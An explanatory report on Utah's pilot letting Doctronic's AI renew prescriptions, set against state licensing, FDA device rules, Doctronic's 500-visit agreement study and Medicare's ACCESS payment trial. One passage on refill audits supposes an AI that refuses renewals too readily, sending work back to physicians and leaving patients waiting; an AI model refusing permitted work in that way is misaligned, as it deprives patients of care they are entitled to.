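# Utah's Doctronic prescription pilot and the 2026 federal programs for AI in medical care

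## Who may prescribe, who approves medical software and who pays for care

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system renews prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses. State officials had started the pilot in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The system, from the New York start-up Doctronic, handles about 190 common drugs, and physicians check every decision in the first phase. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the pilot as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

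On the same day, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees drugs and medical devices, issued two revised guidance documents that let more wearables and more software for clinicians reach the market without its review. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented them at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, where he also promised a new regulatory framework for AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) pointed out that the FDA had issued both documents without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size, and that neither document specifically mentions AI. Utah's news release does not mention the FDA.

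Utah's decision was about who may prescribe, and the FDA's was about which products need its permission before sale. American law treats these as separate questions and leaves a third, what the government will pay for, largely to the agency that runs Medicare. A company that wants its AI to treat patients can satisfy one of these authorities and still lack permission or payment from the others.

### State licenses

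States license physicians and other clinicians, and state law defines the practice of medicine. Eric Bressman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the system to the late nineteenth century, when states began licensing in response to unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, showed how widely the quality of teaching varied, and reforms followed. State boards still grant the licenses, but they rely on much the same national requirements for schools and examinations, so a physician licensed in Ohio has met roughly the standard that Utah would have set. No such common standard exists for an AI, which is Bressman's main complaint about the pilot in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

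The law firm Quarles explains in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most state laws on medicine and pharmacy assume the prescriber is a licensed human. Some legislatures have begun to make this assumption explicit. Oregon, for example, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 1, 2026. Utah instead allows its Office of AI Policy (OAIP), part of the Department of Commerce, to sign regulatory mitigation agreements. Each is a contract that suspends named state rules for one company, for a limited time and under conditions.

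Such a contract can suspend only Utah's own rules. It cannot waive federal law, and it does not bind other states. Quarles lists the questions this leaves for a pharmacist in another state: whether an AI's renewal is valid there, whether a pharmacy may transfer it, and whether the record will show that an AI made the decision.

### The FDA and medical devices

The FDA's authority over software depends on whether the software meets the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As the agency's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* explains, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The definition also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, provided they do not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism,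 as a drug would. Software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device can qualify.

Because the law depends on what a product is "intended" for, a maker's statements about its product can decide whether the law applies. The maker has to state the product's general purpose, then the disease and the patients it is for. Under the January guidance, a glucose monitor that helps people judge what they eat can count as a general wellness product, a low-risk product for healthy living that the FDA chooses not to regulate as a device, but a monitor sold for managing diabetes cannot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*.

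For products that are devices, the route to market depends on risk:

- Class I, the lowest risk: most products need no FDA review before sale.
- Class II, moderate risk: most need what the agency calls 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- Class III, the highest risk: most need premarket approval, which calls for evidence that the device is safe and effective.

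A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predecessor can take a separate route named De Novo.

This scheme developed around devices such as pacemakers and glucose meters. Bressman finds it workable for software with one narrow job, such as reading a CT scan, because the maker can test the software on a finite set of cases. The scheme fits generative AI poorly, since one model may interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients. When he wrote in April 2026, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI model.

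Software can avoid device regulation in two ways. First, Congress can exclude it from the legal definition of a device, as the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 did for some clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations about a patient's care. This exclusion is for tools that advise professionals. The FDA's device policies still cover software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition, according to the agency's page on *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Second, the FDA can use enforcement discretion, which means it states that it will not enforce a legal requirement against a class of products, even though they are still legally devices.

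Gonzalez and Newberger give an example from the January guidance: decision software that offers a clinician a single recommendation because only one is medically appropriate. The FDA could have read the statute as excluding such software. Instead, it said that the software fails the statutory test for exclusion but that it will not enforce the rules. A developer can sell the product either way, but the FDA can later withdraw its enforcement discretion.

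The FDA had made no public comment on the Utah pilot by April 2026, according to Bressman, so Doctronic had no announced policy to rely on. The company says its AI falls under the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that some experts think it has crossed into the FDA's jurisdiction. Doctronic's executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had sought the agency's permission.

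The line between federal and state authority was easier to draw when a medical product and its user were separate. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) leaves practitioners free to prescribe any legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. So the FDA regulated a scanner, while the state regulated the radiologist who used it. An AI that renews prescriptions by itself is a product doing a practitioner's work, so both the FDA and the states have some claim to regulate it.

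### Medicare

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. CMS does not license anyone, and the Medicare statute gives federal officials no authority to supervise or control the practice of medicine (the section is titled *Prohibition against any Federal interference* in the U.S. Code). CMS influences care mainly through what it pays for and on what terms.

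Traditional Medicare, the part that the government insures directly, mostly pays fee-for-service, which means a set amount for each visit, test or procedure that has a billing code. This suits software badly, because a program that checks a patient's blood pressure every morning and sends advice when it rises performs hundreds of small acts a year. Each costs next to nothing, and few of them fit a billing code. If CMS paid for every act, a company could multiply them at almost no cost, but if it pays for none, the company has no income from Medicare, however healthy the patient becomes. A clinic paid for visits also loses income when software makes some of them unnecessary. ACCESS, the ten-year payment trial that CMS opened in July 2026, is meant to avoid these problems by tying part of the payment to patients' health.

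Renewals show the same gap on a small scale. A physician who approves one between visits usually gets no separate payment for the time.

### An ordinary renewal

A prescription for a long-term drug allows a fixed number of fills. While any remain, the pharmacy can dispense the next one without asking the prescriber. When they run out or the prescription expires, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorization to keep dispensing a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Everyday speech and much of the medical literature use "refill" for both the next fill and a renewal.

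To renew a prescription, the patient asks the pharmacy or the clinic. A pharmacy that gets the request sends it to the prescriber, often through Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and sometimes still by fax. The network's technical rules, in Surescripts' *RxRenewal*, allow five responses. The prescriber can approve the request as it stands, approve it with a different number of fills, replace the prescription if anything else has to change (such as the dose), deny it with a reason, or mark it as pending. The rules forbid systems from responding automatically, without letting the recipient review the request. The only exceptions listed are denials, for instance when the patient has died. After an approval, the pharmacy fills the prescription and tells the patient it is ready.

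Most of the wait for a refill falls between the request and the answer. In *Implementation of a Multidisciplinary Medication Refill Protocol*, Khan, Kram and colleagues (2023) measured this time using electronic health record time stamps from two family medicine clinics in Milwaukee. The first clinic had sent requests to individual physicians. It then created a post for a nurse to handle them, using a protocol that considered the type of drug and the dates of the patient's last refill and last visit. The nurse passed on only the cases that needed a physician. Among residents (physicians in training), the median time to close a request fell from 383 minutes to 79.

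A minority of requests took much longer than the median. Because of them, the standard deviation of response times averaged 14.5 days before the protocol and was still 6 days afterwards. Khan and colleagues did not measure the causes of these delays, but they informally noticed requests with missing information, patients who had to be seen first, physicians on vacation or assigned to hospital wards, and unusually busy weeks. Software that answers at any hour could plausibly shorten waits caused by absent or overloaded staff, but it would do much less for a patient who is overdue for an examination.

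OSF HealthCare, a hospital group, tells patients that a prescription request made through its online portal usually takes two to three business days, and that going to the pharmacy is usually quicker.

*Management of Prescription Refills in Primary Care* (Ferrell, Aspy and Mold, 2006) audited five Oklahoma practices and counted an average of 63 refill requests per physician per week. The practice with the most decision errors had both an electronic record and a written protocol for its staff, and nearly all the errors were refusals of renewals that the physician would have granted. The written rules were too rigid for the variety of patients. An AI that refuses too readily might harm few people directly, but it would likewise send work back to the physician and leave patients waiting.

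Some of the inconvenience of renewing a prescription is deliberate. Physicians in the Oklahoma network told Ferrell and colleagues that they limited refills so that patients would come back for follow-up. When a visit was due, the audited clinics typically granted a one-month supply and had the pharmacist tell the patient to book an appointment before asking for more. Renewal is therefore one of the few set times when someone reviews the treatment, and a faster process has to move that review elsewhere.

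Physicians can also reduce refill requests without AI. The American Medical Association encourages them to write 90-day prescriptions with four refills for stable patients. Marie Brown, an internist and the association's director of practice redesign, says this halves the number of requests compared with a single refill. The association's article *Physicians can save 2 hours a day with annual prescription refills* (Garvey, 2024) reports that in Brown's own practice the change saved her an hour a day and her nurse another hour. She had worried that patients would stop coming in, but few did.

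Utah supports the pilot with two figures, but its release cites no source for either. The Utah Department of Commerce says renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz blames patients' failure to take their drugs for more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. It is plausible that renewals make up most medication activity. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2021) also starts from the observation that people use most medicines on renewed prescriptions, though the study is Finnish. The $100 billion figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost, side effects and forgetting, and the release does not estimate how much of it comes from slow renewals.

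### The federal policy behind the programs

The federal programs of that winter fit *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which was published on July 23, 2025, and contains more than 90 recommendations by the American Hospital Association's (2025) count. The plan names health care as a sector that is especially slow to adopt AI, and attributes this to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It calls for a "try-first" culture and for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies test products under relaxed rules, which the FDA and other agencies would enable. Utah runs its own sandbox under state legislation.

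The plan aims to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but it also says that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 went further and told federal agencies to look for state AI measures they could challenge. The law firm Quarles says Utah's pilot appears to conflict with that order. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, notes that the order leaves state authority over medical practice in place and that the pilot may suit the administration's wish for faster adoption. Sheppard Mullin's reading seems better for now, since Utah is lifting restrictions on an AI company.

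Utah and the federal agencies took these steps in December 2025 and January 2026:

- **December 2025:** CMS announces ACCESS, a Medicare payment trial for technology-supported chronic care.
- **December 2025:** The FDA announces TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that it has not yet authorized, for use within ACCESS.
- **December 2025:** Doctronic's renewal pilot starts in Utah.
- **January 6, 2026:** Utah announces the Doctronic pilot publicly.
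- **January 6, 2026:** The FDA publishes its revised guidance on decision software and wellness products.
- **January 13, 2026:** ARPA-H, the federal health research agency, announces ADVOCATE, a program to build an AI agent for heart disease.

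## Utah's AI sandbox law and Doctronic's evidence before launch, 2024 to 2025

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), usually called SB 149, is the state law behind the Doctronic pilot. It took effect on May 1, 2024, more than a year and a half before the federal programs described above. Most of it looks like consumer protection. People in licensed occupations must disclose when a client is dealing with generative AI, and a business cannot avoid a consumer protection charge by blaming its software. Even with disclosure, anyone who provides a licensed service through AI must meet the occupation's requirements, which ruled out an AI that renews prescriptions.

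The same law set up OAIP, which opened in July 2024 according to GovTech, and the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, a research program that the office runs. The office chooses topics to study and recommends new laws in a report to a legislative committee before the end of each November. It can also grant companies exceptions by signing regulatory mitigation agreements with them.

### Who can get relief, and for how long

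Any company whose AI product runs into a Utah rule can apply, in any industry. OAIP's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the law may be ambiguous about the product or may actually forbid it. In either case, the applicant argues that legislators probably never meant to block such a use. SB 149 requires the applicant to show that:

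- it has the expertise to develop and test the technology responsibly;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- the technology offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers, which may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks;
- the scale, scope and duration of the test are suitably limited.

This is a low bar by medical standards. The benefits need only be potential, and the law does not require a clinical trial or any other particular kind of evidence. OAIP may consult outside experts but does not have to.

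OAIP can grant relief only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. In Doctronic's case, that agency was Utah's Division of Professional Licensing. OAIP can end the arrangement at any time for any reason.

Under the 2024 law, an agreement could last 12 months and be extended once, for up to another 12. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, 2026, allows two extensions, for a total of three years, and requires the office to audit participants regularly. The chapter that created the office was originally set to be repealed on May 1, 2025. Lawmakers later moved the repeal date to July 1, 2027, according to an update to Werner's *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (2024).

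The 2024 law was less clear about how much an agreement could permit. It defined regulatory mitigation mostly as lighter penalties, such as lower fines or time to correct a violation, but another clause implied that agreements could waive requirements. The office's first agreement, signed in December 2024, followed the narrower definition. It gave ElizaChat, the maker of a mental wellness app for teenagers, 30 days to correct any case in which the app held a conversation that requires a therapist's license, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Doctronic's agreement went much further because the product's purpose was to do a licensed professional's work. The 2026 amendments clarified that an agreement can permit an AI product that a law would otherwise block.

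### Why officials prefer a temporary waiver

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence. Most of Utah's rules are older than the technology, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. The office hopes to learn from a pilot whether and how a rule should change.

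To write a general rule for prescription renewals, legislators would need to know how often the software makes mistakes, which drugs cause problems and how much physician review is necessary. Nobody can collect that information from real patients while the practice is illegal. A waiver for one company provides some of this information on a small scale, and the state can withdraw the waiver without passing another law.

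OAIP has not settled on a permanent system either. Its slides for the state medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list four options. Physicians could supervise the AI, or the state could license it somewhat as it licenses physicians, with an FDA evaluation followed by a monitored "digital residency." The third option relies on structured clinical trials, and the fourth on monitoring a model throughout its life cycle. If Utah had passed a general rule in 2025, the state would have had to choose among these options with little evidence.

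However, the state can learn only as much from a waiver as the resulting data allow, and Doctronic itself supplies the monthly reports on its pilot. The law also gave the office the jobs of studying the risks of AI and encouraging its development in Utah, which can conflict. The 2026 amendments changed the second job to encouraging "responsible deployment."

### Doctronic's business and its choice of renewals

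Doctronic had offered a free chatbot since September 2023. Its proposal to the state is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, this document is the signed contract, last signed on October 24, 2025. The company reported more than 14 million chats and tens of thousands of users a day. People could describe their symptoms anonymously and then choose to pay $39 for a video visit with a physician. Doctronic worked with physicians in all 50 states, including more than 100 in Utah.

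The company wanted its AI to do more of the work, and the proposal names chronic conditions, renewals and patient intake as routine care the AI could handle. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Matt Pavelle, who founded Doctronic with the physician Adam Oskowitz, also sees the AI handling low-risk prescriptions beyond renewals, for conditions such as strep throat.

Renewals were a natural first step because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. As the proposal points out, clinicians often renew a drug without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions that a chatbot can ask. Doctronic argued that such a low-risk encounter deserved lighter regulation. A plausible commercial reason, which the proposal does not mention, is that a person with high blood pressure needs renewals for years, while a person with a sinus infection may use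 the chatbot only once.

Doctronic based its case to Utah on access to care. All but five of the state's counties had too few primary care physicians in at least part of their territory. Utah had already widened the prescribing powers of nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others, but the company argued that this had not solved the problem.

The proposal estimates that missed medication costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year, citing a 2017 publication of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The state's news release gave no source for the cost. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, but he counted unaffordable medicine as friction, so the share that Doctronic could address must be smaller.

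Oskowitz said Doctronic chose Utah because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and its officials were collaborative and interested in data.

### The 500-visit study

The main evidence in the proposal was Doctronic's own study. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with human clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All the authors, including both of Doctronic's founders, own equity in the company. An article on the company's website, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test*, credits the work to Doctronic and to researchers from the University of California San Francisco. Oskowitz is the only author with a post at the university.

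Each patient first chatted with the AI, for a median of 8.4 minutes. The system has more than 100 components built on large language models, each with its own clinical role. It produced a note with the patient's history, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. The clinicians included physicians and other qualified practitioners, and all were free to use the AI's note.

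The researchers then gave each pair of notes to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, along with written criteria for deciding whether the notes matched. People had checked a random selection of pairs while the team developed these instructions. The results were:

| Comparison | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 405 of 500 (81%) | The same or a similar condition, a subtype, or a related complication |
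| Any of the AI's top four diagnoses | 477 of 500 (95.4%) | The same, for at least one diagnosis |
| Treatment plan | 496 of 500 (99.2%) | A similar core approach, even with different drugs or doses |

These criteria were generous. "Leg swelling" in one note matched "deep vein thrombosis" (a blood clot) in the other. Two treatment plans could count as aligned if only one included a test, or if one contained everything in the other plus more. The model was instructed to judge whether the plans would lead to similar results. Specific drugs and doses could vary, and ibuprofen and naproxen were interchangeable.

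The AI's plans were also long and full of conditions, which made them easier to count as matching the clinicians' plans. In one published example, a woman had a sore throat, and her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep. The AI listed a virus as the most likely cause and recommended amoxicillin only if a strep test was positive. The clinician diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. GPT-4 counted the plans as aligned, which is defensible under the criteria, but only the clinician's plan would have sent a prescription to a pharmacist.

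GPT-4 could also be too strict. For a man with trouble swallowing, both notes called for an endoscopy and continued use of an acid-reducing drug, yet the model marked the plans as inconsistent. A separate score, from 0 to 10, rated how similarly a physician would understand the case from the two notes, and it averaged 6.1. That is hard to reconcile with near-perfect agreement, although the score also reflected differences in emphasis and detail.

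The clinicians saw the AI's answer before they gave their own, which is a more serious weakness. In the strep case, the clinician's plan consists mainly of a statement that the two had reviewed the plan "from intake," meaning the AI's. In another example, the clinician's prescription for oral thrush repeats the AI's almost word for word, including the range of doses. Some of the agreement therefore comes from comparing the AI's answer with itself. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the note first may have biased the clinicians toward it and recommend testing clinicians who have not seen it.

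### The review of the mismatches

One board-certified physician examined the cases in which GPT-4 had found different first diagnoses. Hayat and colleagues count 97 of these, although 405 matches out of 500 should leave 95. The physician's verdicts were:

- In 35 cases (36.1%), the AI's note was better.
- In 9 cases (9.3%), the clinician's note was better.
- In 36 cases (37.1%), the diagnoses were really the same, but the clinician had worded the diagnosis too vaguely for GPT-4 to recognize the match.
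- In 17 cases (17.5%), the physician could not decide.

Agreement on diagnosis may be higher than 81%, since including the cases in the third group would raise it to about 88%. Some cases in the first group also reflect well on the AI. In one, a woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The clinician advised ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms, while the AI recommended urine and blood tests and a scan for kidney stones. The reviewer preferred the AI's note.

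But the reviewer knew which notes came from the AI. This was impractical to hide because the AI's notes were so uniform that a reader could recognize them after a few pairs. The result also depends on one person's judgment of written notes, and a thorough note can look better than a short one from a clinician who examined the patient by video. Nobody followed up with the patients to see which diagnosis was right.

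Hayat and colleagues state that their findings show agreement, not accuracy, but Doctronic's marketing claims accuracy. The company's article about the study claims "accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians," and its company page presents the 99.2% figure under the heading "Accurate Answers." When the pilot became public, a Fortune (2026) article about renewals reported the company's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Utah's regulators could see the difference between agreement and accuracy because Doctronic had attached the full study to its proposal.

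### Why the study says little about renewals

In urgent care, a patient has a new complaint and the clinician has to find a reasonable treatment, of which there may be several. In a renewal, the drug and dose are already fixed, and the decision is whether the patient should keep taking them for another 30, 60 or 90 days. Neither the AI nor the clinicians in the study were asked to make that decision.

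Its scoring also did not account for the details that matter most in a renewal, the exact drug and dose. Two plans could count as aligned even if they had different drugs from the same class or different doses of the same drug. Renewing a prescription at last year's dose after the patient's doctor has lowered it is an error, even if the general approach is similar.

The patients were also different. Their most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and their median age was 39. About half had two or more chronic conditions, so many were presumably taking long-term drugs, but the study did not assess whether they should keep taking them. High blood pressure was the main diagnosis in only nine visits, and an underactive thyroid was the main diagnosis in five.

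Even a high agreement rate on actual renewals could mislead, because most requests are routine. If a careful physician would approve 95 of every 100 requests, software that approved all 100 would agree with the physician 95% of the time but miss all five that should have been refused. Regulators need to know how often the AI catches those few requests, which an overall agreement rate does not show.

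Rare errors are also hard to rule out with 500 cases. Hayat and colleagues found no case in which the AI invented a diagnosis or treatment, but they calculated that the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. In the study, a clinician saw each patient afterwards and could correct mistakes, whereas the later phases of Utah's pilot allow the drug to go out before a physician looks at the case.

Harm from a long-term drug can take months to appear and may show up first in a blood test, so a comparison of notes written on the same day cannot detect it.

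The study does support the more modest claim that Doctronic's AI could interview hundreds of real patients and write plans that clinicians seldom contradicted outright. This is relevant to renewals, which also start with an interview. But Doctronic could have tested renewals directly before launch by running its AI on past requests, comparing its answers with decisions physicians had made without seeing those answers, and checking the patients' later records for harm. Its proposal cites no such test. Utah instead relied on physician review in the pilot's first phase to produce the evidence.

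### The vetting of the drug list

With so little evidence about renewals, much depended on which drugs the AI could renew. Doctronic undertook to propose a formulary for the state to consider, and the final list is part of the contract. Outside medical advice mattered here, because the program's overseers are five AI specialists and none of them is a doctor, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

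The state did not describe the vetting until April 2026, in a letter titled *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes and safeguards, many of which the state adopted. In the letter, the state did not identify these reviewers or name any drug removed at their request. The state medical board was not involved, and its head told Perrone that members learned of the pilot from the news.

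Doctronic's proposal ruled out controlled substances, which the law restricts because of their potential for abuse. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company also took all injectable drugs off the list for safety, including diabetes treatments that he hopes to add later. The signed formulary includes ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and several muscle relaxants, so Fortune's report that the pilot excludes drugs for pain management cannot be literally true.

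The formulary is also broader than the pilot's stated purpose. In its letter, the state describes renewals for specific chronic conditions, but the list includes the cough suppressant benzonatate and a combination remedy for coughs and colds. Few patients seem likely to need 90-day renewals of either. Doctronic had proposed to cover the most commonly prescribed drugs in Utah, which may be why they are on the list.

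The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes a more formal review for clinical pilots, in which independent clinicians, an advisory network, and a working group of the medical board examine each proposal. The working group was formed in 2026, so it had no part in approving Doctronic.

Utah decided that the AI should not renew two drugs that reviewers had left on the signed list before launch, and a contract change since removed them. One is butalbital, a sedative in a combination pill for headaches. The other is flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

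## December 2025: Medicare's ACCESS payments and the FDA's TEMPO pilot

In early December 2025, the month Doctronic's pilot began in Utah, CMS announced Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS), a new way for Medicare to pay organizations that treat chronic illness largely through technology. The FDA announced a companion pilot, TEMPO, that lets ACCESS patients use certain devices the agency has not yet authorized. Together, the two programs give some companies a route to Medicare payment and FDA permission, neither of which Utah's contract with Doctronic could provide.

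CMS's Innovation Center runs ACCESS, a trial that lasts from July 5, 2026 to June 30, 2036. Congress created the center in the Affordable Care Act to test new ways of paying for care, and Section 1115A of the Social Security Act lets it waive ordinary Medicare payment rules for a trial. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the health secretary may make ACCESS permanent if it saves money without harming quality, or improves quality without raising costs, and if CMS's actuaries certify the result. HFMA's *CMS Innovation Center Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model*, a summary for health care finance managers, lists 66 earlier trials as inactive or withdrawn and only one as authorized for expansion.

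### Who can take part in ACCESS

CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* requires an organization to be enrolled in Medicare Part B, which covers physicians' services, and able to bill under its fee schedule. Laboratories and suppliers of medical equipment cannot join. A software company can qualify only by becoming a medical provider. Every participating organization must appoint a physician as medical director, and every clinician who gives or supervises care must be enrolled in Medicare and hold the appropriate state license. The organization must also follow federal privacy law and the FDA's device rules.

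Within those limits, CMS leaves the method of treatment open. Clinicians may provide most of the care, using video visits, remote monitoring and AI to help, or software may deliver the treatment directly while a clinician oversees it. In one of CMS's examples, an AI guides exercises for joint and muscle pain while a physical therapist supervises. Organizations may also prescribe and manage drugs.

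Patients must have traditional Medicare to enroll. Members of private Medicare Advantage plans and people in hospice care are not eligible. Patients can sign up with an organization directly, without a referral. *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes this as unusual. Patients keep their other doctors and all their Medicare benefits, and after 90 days they can leave or switch to another organization. An organization can drop a patient only for a few reasons, such as a move out of its area or a documented loss of contact.

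CMS may randomly assign a small share of people who try to enroll to a control group that continues with ordinary Medicare care. Comparing the two groups should eventually give better evidence about ACCESS than the organizations' own success rates, because some patients would have improved anyway.

### The tracks and their health targets

ACCESS began with four groups of conditions, which CMS calls tracks. Together they affect about two-thirds of people with Medicare, according to Medical Economics (2026). The annual payments per patient come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*:

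| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with at least two of these: abnormal cholesterol or other blood fats, obesity (or overweight with a large waist), prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, stage 3 chronic kidney disease, or disease caused by narrowed arteries | $420 | $210 |
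| Musculoskeletal | People with joint, bone or muscle pain lasting more than three months | $180 | None |
| Behavioral health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

An organization must manage every condition a patient has within the track. For most measures, the patient can succeed either by reaching a fixed level, which CMS calls control, or by improving enough from the starting point. In the $420 track, the targets are:

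- **Blood pressure:** a systolic (upper) reading below 130 mm Hg, or at least 15 points lower than at the start.
- **Weight:** a body mass index below 30 with no more than 5% weight gain, or a 5% weight loss.
- **Blood sugar, for patients with diabetes:** an HbA1c below 7.5%, or a drop of one percentage point. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over about three months.
- **LDL cholesterol, for patients with abnormal cholesterol or arterial disease:** below 100 mg/dL (70 for those with arterial disease), or a drop of 30.

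The early track uses the same targets for blood pressure and weight. A patient with prediabetes must finish the year with an HbA1c below 6.5%, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The pain and mental health tracks rely on questionnaires. A patient with moderate depression, for example, has to improve by five points on a standard 27-point scale.

A patient counts as a success only after meeting all the required targets, and only if the organization reports them on time. If an organization gets 80% of its patients to each of three targets, and reaching one doesn't affect the chance of reaching the others, only 51% of patients would meet all three. With a fourth target, the figure would fall to 41%. The real shares would probably be somewhat higher, because a patient who takes one drug reliably is likely to take the others too.

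Patients who quit or stop responding count as failures. CMS leaves out only those who move away or lose their eligibility.

CMS later relaxed one requirement for success. Its request for applications required final results at the end of the 12 months so that improvements would have to last. The later payment rules let an organization report success up to 90 days early in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks and up to 180 days early in the other two. The success still counts if the patient then gets worse. A patient with back pain could therefore count as a success after six months and be in as much pain at the end of the year as at the start. CMS collects the later readings, but only for monitoring and evaluation.

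Some of the 15-point drops in blood pressure that the payment formula rewards may also come from natural variation. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and people may be more likely to seek help after a high reading. The next reading will tend to be lower even without treatment. CMS can use the control group to correct for this in its evaluation, but the payment formula doesn't correct for it.

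### What Medicare pays, and when

The amounts in the table include the patient's 20% share. Medicare pays the other 80%, which is at most $336 a year in the $420 track. An organization may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone. CMS adds $15 in the first year for rural patients in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks because connected devices cost more to distribute in rural areas.

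This money has to cover the clinicians, the software and, in those two tracks, a connected blood pressure cuff. It does not cover drugs, laboratory tests or scans, which financially separate businesses bill to Medicare as usual.

CMS had planned to pay quarterly but changed to monthly payments before the launch. For the first six months of a patient's year, it pays the organization one-twelfth of Medicare's annual share each month. It withholds the payments for the other six months until the year is over. It then works out what percentage of the organization's patients met all their targets. Until the end of 2027, 50% is enough for full payment. Below that level, the rule is:

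**Fraction of the annual payment earned = percentage of patients who met all targets ÷ 50**

The reduction cannot exceed half of the annual payment, so an organization with very poor results still keeps what it received in the first six months, but CMS can end the organization's participation.

A second rule is meant to keep Medicare from paying twice for the same care. At least 90% of an organization's patients must go without certain new services from other providers for the same condition, such as a physical therapy evaluation for back pain. If the share is lower, CMS reduces the organization's payment in proportion, by at most 25%. If both rules call for a reduction, CMS applies only the larger one. The other provider still receives its normal fee.

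The organization cannot bill Medicare's ordinary fees for an enrolled patient during the care period. The ban also covers its affiliates, including any business in which it owns a stake of 5% or more, and Medicare's claims systems block such bills automatically. Without the ban, a company could collect the fixed payment and also charge for every visit.

But the ban also covers other services the organization provides to the same patient, whatever their purpose. A family practice that enrolled one of its own patients in the depression track would earn at most $180 for the year and could not bill Medicare for treating that patient's pneumonia. This makes ACCESS much more attractive to a company that treats only a few conditions than to a family practice. It also matters for the later proposal to extend the program to primary care. CMS suggests that a practice could offer ACCESS to people who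 aren't its regular patients and keep billing ordinary fees for those who are.

### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose an organization enrolls 1,000 patients in the $420 track on the same day, and all of them stay for the full year. The maximum is $420,000, of which Medicare's share is $336,000. Medicare pays $28,000 a month for six months and withholds the rest. If few patients use substitute services, the final payment depends only on how many meet their targets:

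| | 60% meet all targets | 40% meet all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in months 1 to 6 | $168,000 | $168,000 |
| Withheld in months 7 to 12 | $168,000 | $168,000 |
| Share of annual payment earned | 100% | 80% (40 ÷ 50) |
| Final payment | $168,000 | $100,800 |
| Total from Medicare | $336,000 | $268,800 |

The patients' own share would add up to $84,000 in either case if the organization collected it.

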